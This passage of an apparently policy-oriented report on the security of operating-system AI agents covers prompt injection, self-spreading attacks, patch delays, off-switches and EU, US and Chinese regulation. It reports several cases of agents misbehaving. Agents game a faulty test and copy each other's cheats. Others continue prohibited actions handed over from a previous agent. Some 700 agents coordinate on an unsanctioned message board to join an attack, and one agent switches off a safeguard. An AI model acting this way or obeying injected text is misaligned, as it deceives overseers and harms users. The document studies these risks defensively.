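Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without any injected instruction. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so a correct program always failed it. The rules required agents to report such problems and forbade them to write code just to pass the test.

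Seven per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94 per cent did when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. Rejecting the cheats did not fully stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the agents who then saw the cheat, 34 per cent still copied it, as the rejected work showed them how to pass the test.

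Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. In the first round afterwards, 11 per cent of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 per cent did. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 per cent of agents cheated after three rounds instead of 30 per cent.

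Unlike a worm, the cheat contained no instruction to copy it or pass it on. Agents saw that it worked and imitated it, and their own work then became an example for others. A filter that looks for hidden commands would find nothing. But the cheating had no outside controller, so it couldn't carry an attacker's demand to steal files.

The habit of cheating is also less likely to spread between people's phones. The agents in Vaid's experiments worked on the same problem and could see each other's answers, which is normal for a team of coding agents but not for the assistants of two friends. The habit was also fairly weak beyond the original problem. When the networks of agents moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but the difference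 nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes.

Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem. Susceptibility varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Other work also suggests that agents are more likely to adopt bad behaviour from other agents than to start it themselves. Wu and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, told agents to continue a half-finished task in which a previous agent had started doing something prohibited. The agents carried out the harmful action in 40 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0 to 5 per cent on normal tasks. They were also more likely to do it than when the researchers asked for it directly. The study tested only one handover at a time, so it doesn't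 show that the behaviour would spread further.

In 2026 a large group of agents organised itself without an outside attacker. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently found each other on a message board during the internal tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who examined the incident at OpenAI's offices, describe the board as unsanctioned in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). These agents were working on the same difficult test, so they had much more reason to cooperate than strangers' phone assistants would.

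Ideas designed to spread can do so in a similar way. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) used an automated search to find messages that persuade agents to adopt a belief and pass it on openly. Some survived ten hops from agent to agent, though their content often changed, and one about AI supremacy faded into general talk about keeping a protocol going. Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones such as a love of whales. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted the supremacy message, while Gemini 3 Flash and two other models adopted it. The paper describes the risk as real but currently limited.

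They also found that a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune. A platform vendor could add such a warning to every copy of its agent at once. It would probably work less well against a worm, since AgentWorm still succeeded 37 per cent of the time despite written warnings. The timing of a warning also matters: in Vaid's teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if nobody had labelled the cheat as accepted, but 82 per cent did if the system had already accepted it.

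## Whether fixes arrive faster than attacks

How much harm an injection does also depends on how quickly someone stops it. The exposure window is the time between the first use of an attack and when a given device is protected against it. During that time, somebody has to notice the attack, work out a fix and get it to the device. A platform vendor has a big advantage in delivering fixes, but the first two steps can take much longer.

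### Why hours matter

Suppose an injection has compromised 100 devices, and the number doubles every six hours. If a fix arrives after 24 hours, 1,600 devices will have been compromised (100 × 2⁴). If it arrives after 72 hours, the number will be about 410,000 (100 × 2¹²), or 256 times as many. If the injection didn't spread, and the attacker instead hijacked another 100 agents every six hours, the same delay would only triple the number of new hijackings. The doubling time is invented, and a real outbreak would slow down as it ran out of agents to reach.

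This example assumes that the fix reaches every device at once. Suppose instead that half the devices install it after 24 hours and the rest never do, and that the fix both blocks the injection and removes it. That leaves 800 compromised devices. Each still reaches one more device every six hours, but half of the devices reached are now protected, so the number compromised grows by half each time instead of doubling. By hour 72, about 20,500 devices are compromised (800 × 1.5⁸). If nine in ten devices install the fix, the number is about 340 (160 × 1.1⁸).

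### Where a vendor can repair an agent

To fix a flaw, a vendor can change its servers, the model, the operating system, or all three. On many Android phones, the manufacturer also has to adapt an operating-system update and distribute it. The times below are rough estimates and exclude the time spent finding a fix.

| Repair | Time to reach devices | Does it help an agent that runs wholly on the device? |
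|---|---|---|
| A filter or switch on the vendor's servers | Minutes to hours | No, unless the device regularly fetches rules from the server |
| A changed or retrained model | Hours to days for new standing instructions, weeks or months for retraining | Only after the device downloads the new version |
| An operating-system update | Days for the first devices, weeks or months for most | Yes |
| An update that a phone maker must pass on | Weeks or months, and never for some phones | Yes, if the maker still supports the phone |

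Running an agent wholly on the device keeps personal data off the vendor's servers, but it also rules out the fastest repair, which is a fix made on those servers. A vendor can recover some of that speed by having devices download a small file of filtering rules every few hours, as antivirus programs do. These rapid updates carry their own risk, since CrowdStrike's faulty update was a file of this kind.

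Android is partly an exception to the slow updates in the last row. Google can update the Gemini app, and some components of Android itself, through its app store without waiting for the phone maker. A fix for a deeper part of the system, such as the virtual windows that Computer Control uses, would probably still have to wait for the phone maker.

### How many devices take updates

Apple's devices update fastest. In February 2026, about five months after iOS 26 came out, Apple reported that it was running on 66 per cent of all iPhones and 74 per cent of those introduced in the previous four years. These figures are for upgrades to a new yearly version, which some people put off because they dislike the changes. Apple can also release smaller security fixes between versions.

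Android updates take much longer to reach devices. In December 2025, six months after Android 16's release, Google found it on 7.5 per cent of devices. Roughly 42 per cent were running Android 12 or older, for which Google had stopped issuing security fixes. That is well over a billion devices, if the total is still close to the three billion active devices Google reported in 2021.

Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 in October 2025 but offered extended updates for a limited period. A month later Jeffrey Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, estimated that about 500 million PCs could run Windows 11 but hadn't moved to it, and that another 500 million were too old to run it. Even on supported PCs, many organisations delay the monthly updates while they test them.

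Most of these neglected devices don't have a system-level agent. Copilot Actions needs Windows 11, and Google's and Apple's newest features need recent hardware. For now, the devices with the most powerful agents are also among the easiest to patch. That will change as today's phones age, unless vendors keep patching the agent for as long as they leave it switched on.

### How soon attackers use new flaws

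In 2026 attackers have sometimes been months ahead of the fix. For example, the hosting company KnownHost saw attempts to exploit a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web servers, as early as 23 February. That was about 64 days before cPanel's public advisory of 28 April, according to webhosting.today's *the cpanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026).

After cPanel privately told hosting companies about the flaw, they had about 27 hours before a security firm published a working attack. *cpanel sessionscribe field notes week 1* (2026) calls this the "entire defensive window". The first filtering rules appeared within three hours of the notice, so defenders could block some attacks while they installed the full repair.

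A published fix can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. When WordPress, the website-building software, fixed a critical flaw on 17 July, the security firm Searchlight Cyber published a tool for checking sites but withheld the technical details to give site owners time to install the fix. Wordfence released firewall protection the same day, according to its *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). A fix made on a vendor's own servers is safer in this respect because outsiders never receive the changed code.

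Searchlight Cyber also argues that AI is now uncovering flaws faster than many organisations can repair them. It sells security services, so it has an interest in this view, but Microsoft's record-breaking monthly updates also support it. All these cases involve ordinary bugs in web software. A system-level agent has such bugs too, in the code around the model, and is also vulnerable to prompt injection.

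### EchoLeak: five months to find a fix

In May 2025, Microsoft fixed the flaw behind EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral credit the server-side fix with closing the hole before the details became public.

Microsoft took nearly five months to find that fix after Aim Security's report in January. Aim co-founder Adir Gruss called this the "very high side of something like this", according to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*. Microsoft first tried to block the attack's routes through each affected app, but this failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and there were too many routes. A hotfix was ready by April, but engineers had to delay it when they found more vulnerabilities in May.

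Another Copilot flaw had taken about as long to fix. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that it was discovered in February 2024 and that Microsoft fixed it in July. Cloud delivery is fast, but in these two cases it accounted for only a tiny part of the time users were exposed.

A fix that takes five months would be far too slow to stop an attack that doubles every six hours. Microsoft could leave Copilot running while its engineers worked because it knew of no attacks on customers. In an outbreak, it would probably have had to stop Copilot from reading outside email, or turn it off, before finding a proper fix.

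### Why prompt injection comes back

Microsoft fixed the 2024 flaw, which let an email make Copilot leak private data through a link. Six months later, Aim found EchoLeak, an attack in which an email did much the same without a click. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

A correct fix for an ordinary bug stops every input that exploits it, but prompt injection exploits the agent's ability to follow instructions, which its owner needs. A filter can learn to recognise wordings that attackers have used, and retraining can make the model less likely to obey similar ones. But nobody can test every way of phrasing a request. Yair's second attack on Gemini, for example, got round the defences Google had added after the first.

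The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be preventable in the way database injection now is. It advised designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the harm they can do. Writing about its Atlas browser the same month, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI's automated attacker was still finding new injections in June 2026, and in October Microsoft's head of security wrote that frontier models cannot be trusted.

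Repairs still help. OpenAI's automated attacker can find injections before criminals do, so the repair can start before the exposure window opens. Vendors can also permanently close a particular route for data to leave. If Copilot can no longer load images from outside addresses, no instruction in an email can make it do so. Such repairs last because ordinary software enforces them, but each covers only one route.

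### PHP2Shell: a leak before the fix

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, had to fix two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. They could not update the affected software themselves. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, were ordinary memory bugs, although researchers used AI to help find them.

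A developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The volunteers and contractors who look after PHP's security considered several fixes, but each risked breaking other software or causing new problems. Because they decided by consensus and nobody had shown a working attack, the work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation calls a "structural failure".

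On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. The Foundation made the repair its top security priority, but it took another 71 days. The plan was to give the largest web hosts the fix privately and publish it on 21 October.

Word of the flaws got out on 20 October, when their catalogue numbers began to circulate online and a Hacker News forum user leaked some information about them. Poireault (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* that French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could install the fix.

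At least one attacker seems to have known of the flaws already. Amazon found an attempt from 17 October in the records of its decoy servers, and it is unclear how the attacker had learned of the flaws. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports that the first suspicious request reached OffSeq's decoys about 16 hours before the fix. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before publication, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and soon millions.

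Very few of these attempts are known to have worked. By 26 October a Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses, but there was no sign of mass break-ins, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One researcher recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys he had made easy to exploit. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking a breach at a European government agency to PHP2Shell.

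The worst known attack was narrow and well prepared. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that started from a list of about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed it to 240 targets and compromised 24, mostly two or three days after the fix came out. The attackers did little on 22 of these beyond leaving themselves a way back in, and concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

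Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, put the number of exposed systems that might be affected at more than 22.6 million. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, writes that so few were compromised because the big hosts had the fix early and the flaws were hard to exploit. It is difficult to say which mattered more. On 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the alarm had been an overreaction.

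The repair is also unfinished. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Versions 8.1 and older get no official fix. OffSeq lists adapted source code for three of those versions, but someone has to install it on each server.

A leaked prompt injection might be easier to use than the PHP flaws were. Attackers had to tailor their PHP code to each kind of server, which took skill and time. An injection is text that anyone can paste into an email, and the agent does much of the tailoring. It would work less reliably, but a platform vendor could not assume attackers would need several days to start.

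### A central off-switch

When a vendor can't find a fix in time, it can turn the agent off. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In the doubling example, 1,600 compromised devices would compromise fewer than two more in that time. But OpenAI's system controls jobs on its own computers. A similar switch for a phone agent would be about as fast if the model ran in the cloud, but if the model ran on the phone, the phone would have to receive the order first.

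The vendor's switch for turning off the agent remotely might not reach a phone that is offline or whose connection an attacker has blocked. The agent could be designed to stop working unless it has checked in with the vendor within the past hour, say. That would make the switch reliable, but it would also stop the agent on aeroplanes and in areas without a signal. If the agent kept running without checking in, the vendor couldn't turn it off on phones that an attacker had cut off.

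People also have to decide to use the switch, and they will hesitate. Early in an outbreak, a vendor may have only 100 reports of odd behavior when deciding whether to turn off an assistant that 60 million people use. Waiting six hours for better evidence lets the outbreak double, but shutting down over a false alarm could strand someone who relies on the assistant because they can't use a touchscreen. Switches that disable only some functions would make the decision easier. A vendor could suspend only the agent's ability to send messages, which would stop most self-spreading injections and still let people set alarms and search their files.

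Turning an agent off doesn't undo the attack. The vendor can't recall data that has already left the device, and an injection stored in the agent's memory or in a shared document, as in the file-sharing experiments, will still be there when the vendor turns the agent back on. Unless the vendor removes these injections first, the outbreak may resume.

The switch is itself a target. A criminal who controlled it could disable the agent everywhere and demand a ransom, and a government could order the vendor to turn the agent off in one country or for one group of people. A mistake by the vendor's staff could cause a similar outage, as CrowdStrike's did. Allowing the switch only to turn features off, and requiring more than one person to approve its use, would limit the damage. A channel that can also rewrite the agent's instructions is far more dangerous, because whoever takes it over can direct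 every copy of the agent.

An agent is also safer to switch off if people can do without it. If users can still open the supermarket's app and order groceries themselves, an outage is an inconvenience. But if the agent has replaced ordinary menus and settings, turning it off could leave people unable to use parts of their phones, so the vendor would be more reluctant to do it.

### One vendor or thousands of app makers

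If thousands of companies each build their own agent, each has to notice a flaw, repair it and release a new version. Suppose 1,000 of them share a flaw and each has a 90 per cent chance of fixing it within a week. About 100 will still be vulnerable by then, and attackers can look for them. PHP is in a similar position, and Whittaker expects patching to continue for some time because PHP is so decentralised and deeply embedded.

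PHP's experience also supports central control because a few large hosts run so many websites that fixing their servers early protected much of the web. But centralization also caused the years of delay before that, since one small team had to agree on the repair and everyone else depended on that team. Platform vendors have far more money and staff than PHP, but a single company can still get its priorities wrong, and its customers usually can't write the fix themselves.

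App makers can respond faster in some ways. They can withdraw a single agent without disrupting an operating system used by a billion people, and app stores can deliver a new version to phones whose makers have stopped updating the operating system. On a five-year-old Android phone, an app-level agent may therefore be easier to repair than one that depends on system components. Many app-level agents also send their requests to a model on servers run by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A better filter or model on those servers can protect hundreds of apps at once, even if the app makers do nothing.

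## Whether platform vendors should have special duties

A company that can repair an agent quickly isn't obliged to do so. Microsoft, Google and Apple have promised many protections, including confirmation prompts, per-app switches and settings that are off by default, but they can weaken most of these in an update. Legislators could turn these promises into legal duties. It is harder to decide whether a company that builds an agent into its operating system should have more duties than one that sells an agent as an app.

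### Why vendors might owe more

Economists who study accident law often argue that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it using the fewest resources. For a system-level agent, that is usually the platform vendor. If 300 million people each needed five minutes to find and change a risky setting, it would take them 25 million hours in total, and many would never do it. A small team at the vendor could change the default for all of them in a few weeks.

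Vendors have their own reasons to prevent attacks, since customers who lose money may leave, but they don't bear all of the harm. In an invented example, a protection costs €30 million and would prevent €100 million of expected harm, of which €20 million would fall on the vendor through lost sales and support calls. A vendor that considered only its own finances would leave the protection out, although society would gain a net €70 million from it. Some of the harm falls on people who never chose the agent, such as contacts who receive a self-spreading injection or friends whose private messages are on the user's phone.

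A system-level agent comes with the phone, whereas users choose their apps. Someone who dislikes the agent can turn it off but can't replace the operating system. LeVasseur, writing about the Signal talk, argues that software closer to the hardware can observe every user of a device and everything they do on it, so different layers should have different duties.

Only the vendor can repair an agent built into the operating system, because customers can't write or sign system updates. Someone with a faulty app-level agent can at least delete it and install a competitor's.

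The lack of choice and the vendor's monopoly on repairs are better reasons than harm to others for treating platform vendors differently. An app-level agent with access to someone's email can also harm that person's contacts, so the argument about harm to others supports duties for everyone who makes agents.

### Why special duties could backfire

Rules tend to cost a small company more per customer than a large one. If a compliance programme costs €20 million a year, a vendor with 300 million users pays about 7 cents for each, while a rival with a million users pays €20. Duties that apply only to platform vendors avoid this problem at first. But a vendor that is held responsible for whatever happens on its platform may pass the burden on by demanding more of every rival that wants access.

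Vendors can also use security as a pretext for obstructing rivals. Scott Morton points out that platforms have used burdensome permissions and warnings to defeat users' choices before. She cites Google's treatment of other app stores on Android, which she says were technically available but effectively useless. A legal duty to protect the platform would give a vendor a more respectable reason to do the same to rival assistants.

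Google already argues that EU law places conflicting demands on it. Kleidermacher and Liderman quote DEKRA, a testing company, as saying that the Digital Markets Act and the Cyber Resilience Act "come into direct conflict" over agents, because the first opens powerful features to outsiders and the second keeps a device's exposure to a minimum. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, makes the same argument.

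The conflict has looked smaller since the Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act in July. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, a manufacturer whose security measures would undermine mandatory interoperability has to document the problem, assess the risk and add other protections. Google can therefore open a feature without automatically breaking the security law, although the guidance isn't binding and nobody has settled which protections would be enough for an assistant that strangers can hijack. EPICENTER's other complaint is stronger. It says that the draft Android measures were designed for conversational assistants and had no mechanism for revising access as agents come to act with less supervision. Under the final decision, Google can suspend an individual assistant, but whenever it gives Gemini a new function within the 11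 features, rivals get it too.

Some critics would rather hold the attacker or the model developer responsible. Attackers are to blame, but many are abroad or never identified, and convicting them doesn't recover stolen data. Model developers are a more useful target, since improving a model helps every product that uses it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides the work among developers, who train models to resist injections; the companies that deploy agents, which limit and monitor what those agents can reach; and users, who decide which permissions to grant. The Forum's members gain from leaving some responsibility with users, but the distinction between developers and deployers is sensible, because the developer influences how often an agent obeys a malicious instruction and the platform vendor, as deployer, influences how much damage follows.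 Google is both developer and platform vendor for Gemini on Android.

Dividing responsibility also makes it easier for each company to blame another. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a paper funded by Microsoft, finds that existing law on agency, product liability and contracts gives only partial guidance when an agent causes harm. It recommends treating an agent's authority as something people can revoke as the agent's behaviour and circumstances change, and keeping records of who authorised what.

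### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for nearly all hardware and software sold in the EU, including app-level agents as well as operating systems. It also addresses blame-shifting by requiring manufacturers to take care that components from other companies, such as language models, don't compromise the security of their products.

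Most of the duties start on 11 December 2027, four months after Google has to open Android's features to rivals. Manufacturers will have to assess each product's risks, design it to reduce them and deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Orrick says a company can't set the acceptable level of risk by its own tolerance or commercial strategy. If the available protections aren't good enough, it may have to change what the product does. This could matter a lot for prompt injection, which nobody knows how to prevent completely. A regulator could conclude that an agent that reads strangers' messages shouldn't also be able to send files without approval.

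The Act also covers servers if the manufacturer is responsible for them and the product needs them to work, so it would probably cover Siri AI's server models. It generally wouldn't cover an assistant that people use only through a website. Free open-source software is also exempt from the main duties if nobody makes money from it, which may exclude some agents like OpenClaw.

Operating systems belong to Class I of the Act's "important" products, which must pass a stricter check before sale. The manufacturer can assess its own product only if it follows an officially recognised standard. Otherwise an outside body must assess it.

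It is less clear how this applies to agents. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025), which describes each class, lists "browsers with AI agent integration" as a kind of browser but doesn't mention agents in its description of operating systems. A product's class depends on its core function, not on extras such as a calculator, and an agent built into Windows would presumably count as an extra. According to Orrick, a manufacturer can do its own assessment of the whole product if it applies the standard to the core function and takes further measures against risks from the rest. Microsoft could then follow the standard for Windows and decide for itself which further measures the agent requires.

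Phones may get an even lighter check. Under the same regulation, a smartphone generally doesn't count as an operating system, because being one isn't its core function. Apple could therefore do its own assessment of an iPhone with Siri AI, with or without a standard, although the security requirements would be the same. Another Class I category, "smart home general purpose virtual assistants", might bring Siri AI and Gemini back under the stricter check. It covers products that take requests in ordinary language and use them to reach other services or control devices at home.

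ETSI, a European standards organisation, is writing the standard for operating systems, EN 304 626. The April draft, *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), applies to every component of the system. It has 21 groups of technical requirements, including access control, secure defaults, updates and logging. None is specific to AI agents, and prompt injection isn't among the draft's 11 categories of threat. Several would still help, such as the one on limiting the impact of an incident, but a company could meet every requirement without testing whether an email can hijack its agent.

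The wording may still change. Public comment on the August version of ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026) closed on 25 October. By 11 November the draft was waiting for a formal vote, and the EU had not yet officially recognised any standard under the Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026).

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had a duty to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix for vulnerabilities or within about a month for incidents. Manufacturers also have to tell affected users. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that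 the reporting duty covers products already on the market and continues after support ends.

A prompt injection that criminals used against a phone agent would probably count as an exploited vulnerability, because the Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. EchoLeak and the attacks on Gemini would not have counted, since only researchers are known to have carried them out. The duty begins when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, which gives companies a slight incentive not to look for vulnerabilities.

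### Liability and the AI Act

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can be liable if it fails to supply a necessary security update, and it doesn't owe the victim any less because a criminal contributed to the harm.

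The directive covers only some of the harm that a hijacked agent can do. If the agent deletes a family's photographs, the owner could claim the cost of recovering them. If it sends a tax return to a criminal or empties a bank account, the owner probably has no claim under the directive, which covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not theft of money or a breach of privacy alone. Victims would then have to rely on data-protection law, banking rules or national law.

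Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect when they sold the product, unless national law rules out this defence. It looks weak for prompt injection, which the industry already knows about. Google might have a better defence if a rival's assistant caused harm through a feature that the Digital Markets Act obliged Google to open, since a manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that results from complying with the law. The rival would still be responsible for its own product.

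The AI Act regulates models separately from the systems built on them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page describes the detailed rules, in force since 10 August, which require developers to give the Commission technical access and allow independent experts to take part. The Commission could use these powers to test whether a model resists injections, but it would learn much less about which apps a phone lets the agent open.

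*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act doesn't define "agent". The Act's rules for finished systems depend mostly on their use. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk and faces strict requirements, while one that handles ordinary customer questions mostly has to disclose that it is an AI. This approach suits specialised products better than a phone agent, which might both book restaurants and sort job applications. The paper also concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace.

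Little official guidance exists. Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the European Commission's AI Office had published none specifically about agents, and in August Kleidermacher and Liderman noted that its strategy for regulating them was still preliminary. The European Union amended the AI Act in 2026, partly because the standards for high-risk systems were late.

### The United States and China

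The United States has no federal law like the Cyber Resilience Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any company whose practices are unfair or deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The condition that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury resembles the argument that people hardly choose a system-level agent.

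Deception may be easier to prove. Google says that Gemini must get confirmation before a purchase, and if that were untrue, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. But the risk of being held to such statements gives careful vendors a reason to promise less. The FTC also mostly acts after something has gone wrong, and for a first offence it usually imposes an order about future conduct instead of a fine.

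NIST, the US standards agency, issues voluntary guidance, but its work on agents is still useful because it includes testing. In January 2025 a NIST team attacked an agent in AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks later used to test CaMeL. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, while the team's strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. In early 2026 NIST asked the public how to secure agents and started an initiative on agent standards.

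China has moved faster on phone agents, largely because of disputes between companies. When the Doubao phone went on sale in December 2025, WeChat and other large apps restricted its assistant, and within days ByteDance limited the assistant's use in financial apps and some games. Earlier that year, Chinese industry associations had published voluntary standards calling for "dual authorisation", which requires an agent to get permission from both the user and the app before acting in that app. Requiring the app's permission protects banks and messaging services, but it also lets a dominant app shut out any agent that threatens its business.

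China's binding reporting rules are broader than the EU's. Since 2021, companies have had to report vulnerabilities in their network products to the industry ministry within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Western researchers worry that state hackers get early access to these reports. The EU has a milder version of this problem, because its reporting platform will collect details of flaws that attackers are already exploiting and that may not yet have a fix. The Cyber Resilience Act limits who can see those details.

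### Eight possible duties

The table lists the purpose of each duty and how an inspector could check compliance. EU law already partly covers some of these duties.

| Duty | Main risk it addresses | Main cost | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off by default | People exposed to an agent they never chose | Fewer people benefit from the agent | Set up a new device, and repeat after major updates |
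| Exclusion of sensitive apps | Theft of messages, health data or money | Some useful errands stop working | Install a marked test app and see whether any agent can read it |
| Staged release | A faulty update that reaches every device | Slower delivery of urgent fixes | Inspect release records |
| A tested off-switch | An outbreak that nobody can fix in time | Outages, and misuse of the switch | Hold a timed drill |
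| Independent attack testing | Weaknesses that the vendor missed or ignored | Testers' fees and delayed releases | Repeat a sample of the tests |
| Incident reporting | Other companies and users learning too late | Staff time, and the risk of leaks | Compare reports with outside researchers' findings |
| Minimum support period | Old devices with powerful, unrepaired agents | Years of extra maintenance | Check that updates reach old models |
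| Stricter duties above a set size | Failures too large for normal recovery | Compliance work, and disputes about counting | Audit the number of active agents |

### Defaults and sensitive apps

"Off by default" needs a precise meaning, because an agent has many functions and few of them are dangerous alone. The Frontier Model Forum describes what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data if it follows a stranger's instructions. A vendor could switch on any two and let the user decide whether to turn on the third. For example, the agent on a new phone might be able to read the calendar and incoming messages but not send anything until the user allows it.

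Defaults could also slow a self-spreading injection. In the earlier example with a reproduction number of 1.2, 30 per cent of people let their agents read messages unprompted. If that function started switched off and only 10 per cent turned it on, the reproduction number would fall to 0.4. The Cyber Resilience Act will require secure default settings, but it doesn't specify whether this means leaving an agent off. Inspectors would have to watch for repeated pop-ups that wear people down until they agree.

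Signal proposes letting developers mark an app as sensitive. An inspector could easily check whether agents respect the marker by publishing a marked test app and trying to read it with each agent. The marker should apply to the vendor's own agent as well as its rivals'. Signal would leave the final decision to the user, so a dominant app could discourage agents but couldn't ban them, which would avoid the worst effect of dual authorisation. A scammer might talk someone into lifting the block, so regulators could require a delay before the change takes effect for banking apps.

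### Releases and off-switches

A staged release sends an update to a small share of devices first. If 60 million phones run an agent, the first 1 per cent is 600,000 phones. Suppose each agent performs one task a day and the update makes one task in 10,000 fail. The vendor could then expect about 60 failures on the first day, perhaps enough to notice, while the other 59.4 million phones would still have the old version.

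Requiring the same rollout schedule for every update would be a mistake, because urgent fixes can't wait a day while an outbreak keeps doubling. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers almost at once, so even a 15-minute first stage would have protected most of them. Changes to a model or its standing instructions can fail in subtler ways and need longer stages. A law could require vendors to release every kind of update in stages and to justify the timing they choose.

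An off-switch that nobody has tried may not work when it is needed. Vendors could hold a yearly drill in which they suspend one of the agent's functions, such as sending messages, on volunteers' phones and measure how long the suspension takes to reach 99 per cent of those phones. An inspector could watch and publish the result. The drill should include phones with poor connections and end with switching the function back on. To deter misuse, the law should specify who may use the switch and require a public record of each use.

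### Testing and reporting

A test is easy to pass if the attacks are weak. If 300 independent attempts of one kind all fail, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that such attempts succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 attempts, all of them failures. Both results apply only to the kind of attack tested. In NIST's tests, a new kind of attack raised the success rate from 11 to 81 per cent.

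Independent testers should therefore be free to invent attacks and adapt them to the product. They should report how many attempts they made, how often they succeeded and what they knew about the agent. The Frontier Model Forum admits that many problems in agent security still lack standard tests, so it is too early for a legal pass mark. A duty on vendors to commission tests, publish a summary and fix the flaws found would work now. The Cyber Resilience Act comes close, though it lets manufacturers do the testing themselves. According to Orrick, they will have to test regularly throughout the support period and review whether new threats require different tests.

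Reporting is the easiest of the eight duties to introduce, because EU law already provides deadlines and a reporting platform. The main gap is incidents that involve no attack. If an agent deletes files by mistake, or switches off a safeguard as OpenAI's did, the incident may not meet the Act's definition of a severe one. Companies can report near misses voluntarily. It would make sense to require reports of serious unprompted misbehaviour and of attacks that researchers have shown to work, once a fix is available. These reports would also help competitors, because a prompt injection that works on one company's model often works on another's.

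### Support periods and size

The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to stop using it sooner, in which case the period can be shorter. Buyers must be able to see when support ends. If a phone can't run the newest version of its operating system, the European Union (2024) expects the manufacturer to keep supplying security updates for the latest version it can run.

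People often keep phones and PCs for longer than five years, and an unsupported agent is more dangerous than an unsupported calculator app. The simplest rule would require vendors either to keep repairing an agent or to withdraw its riskiest powers when support ends. The phone would still work, and a blind user could still ask the assistant to read the screen aloud. Withdrawing powers costs a vendor less than maintaining old software indefinitely, but companies might retire agents early to sell new phones, so the five-year minimum would still matter.

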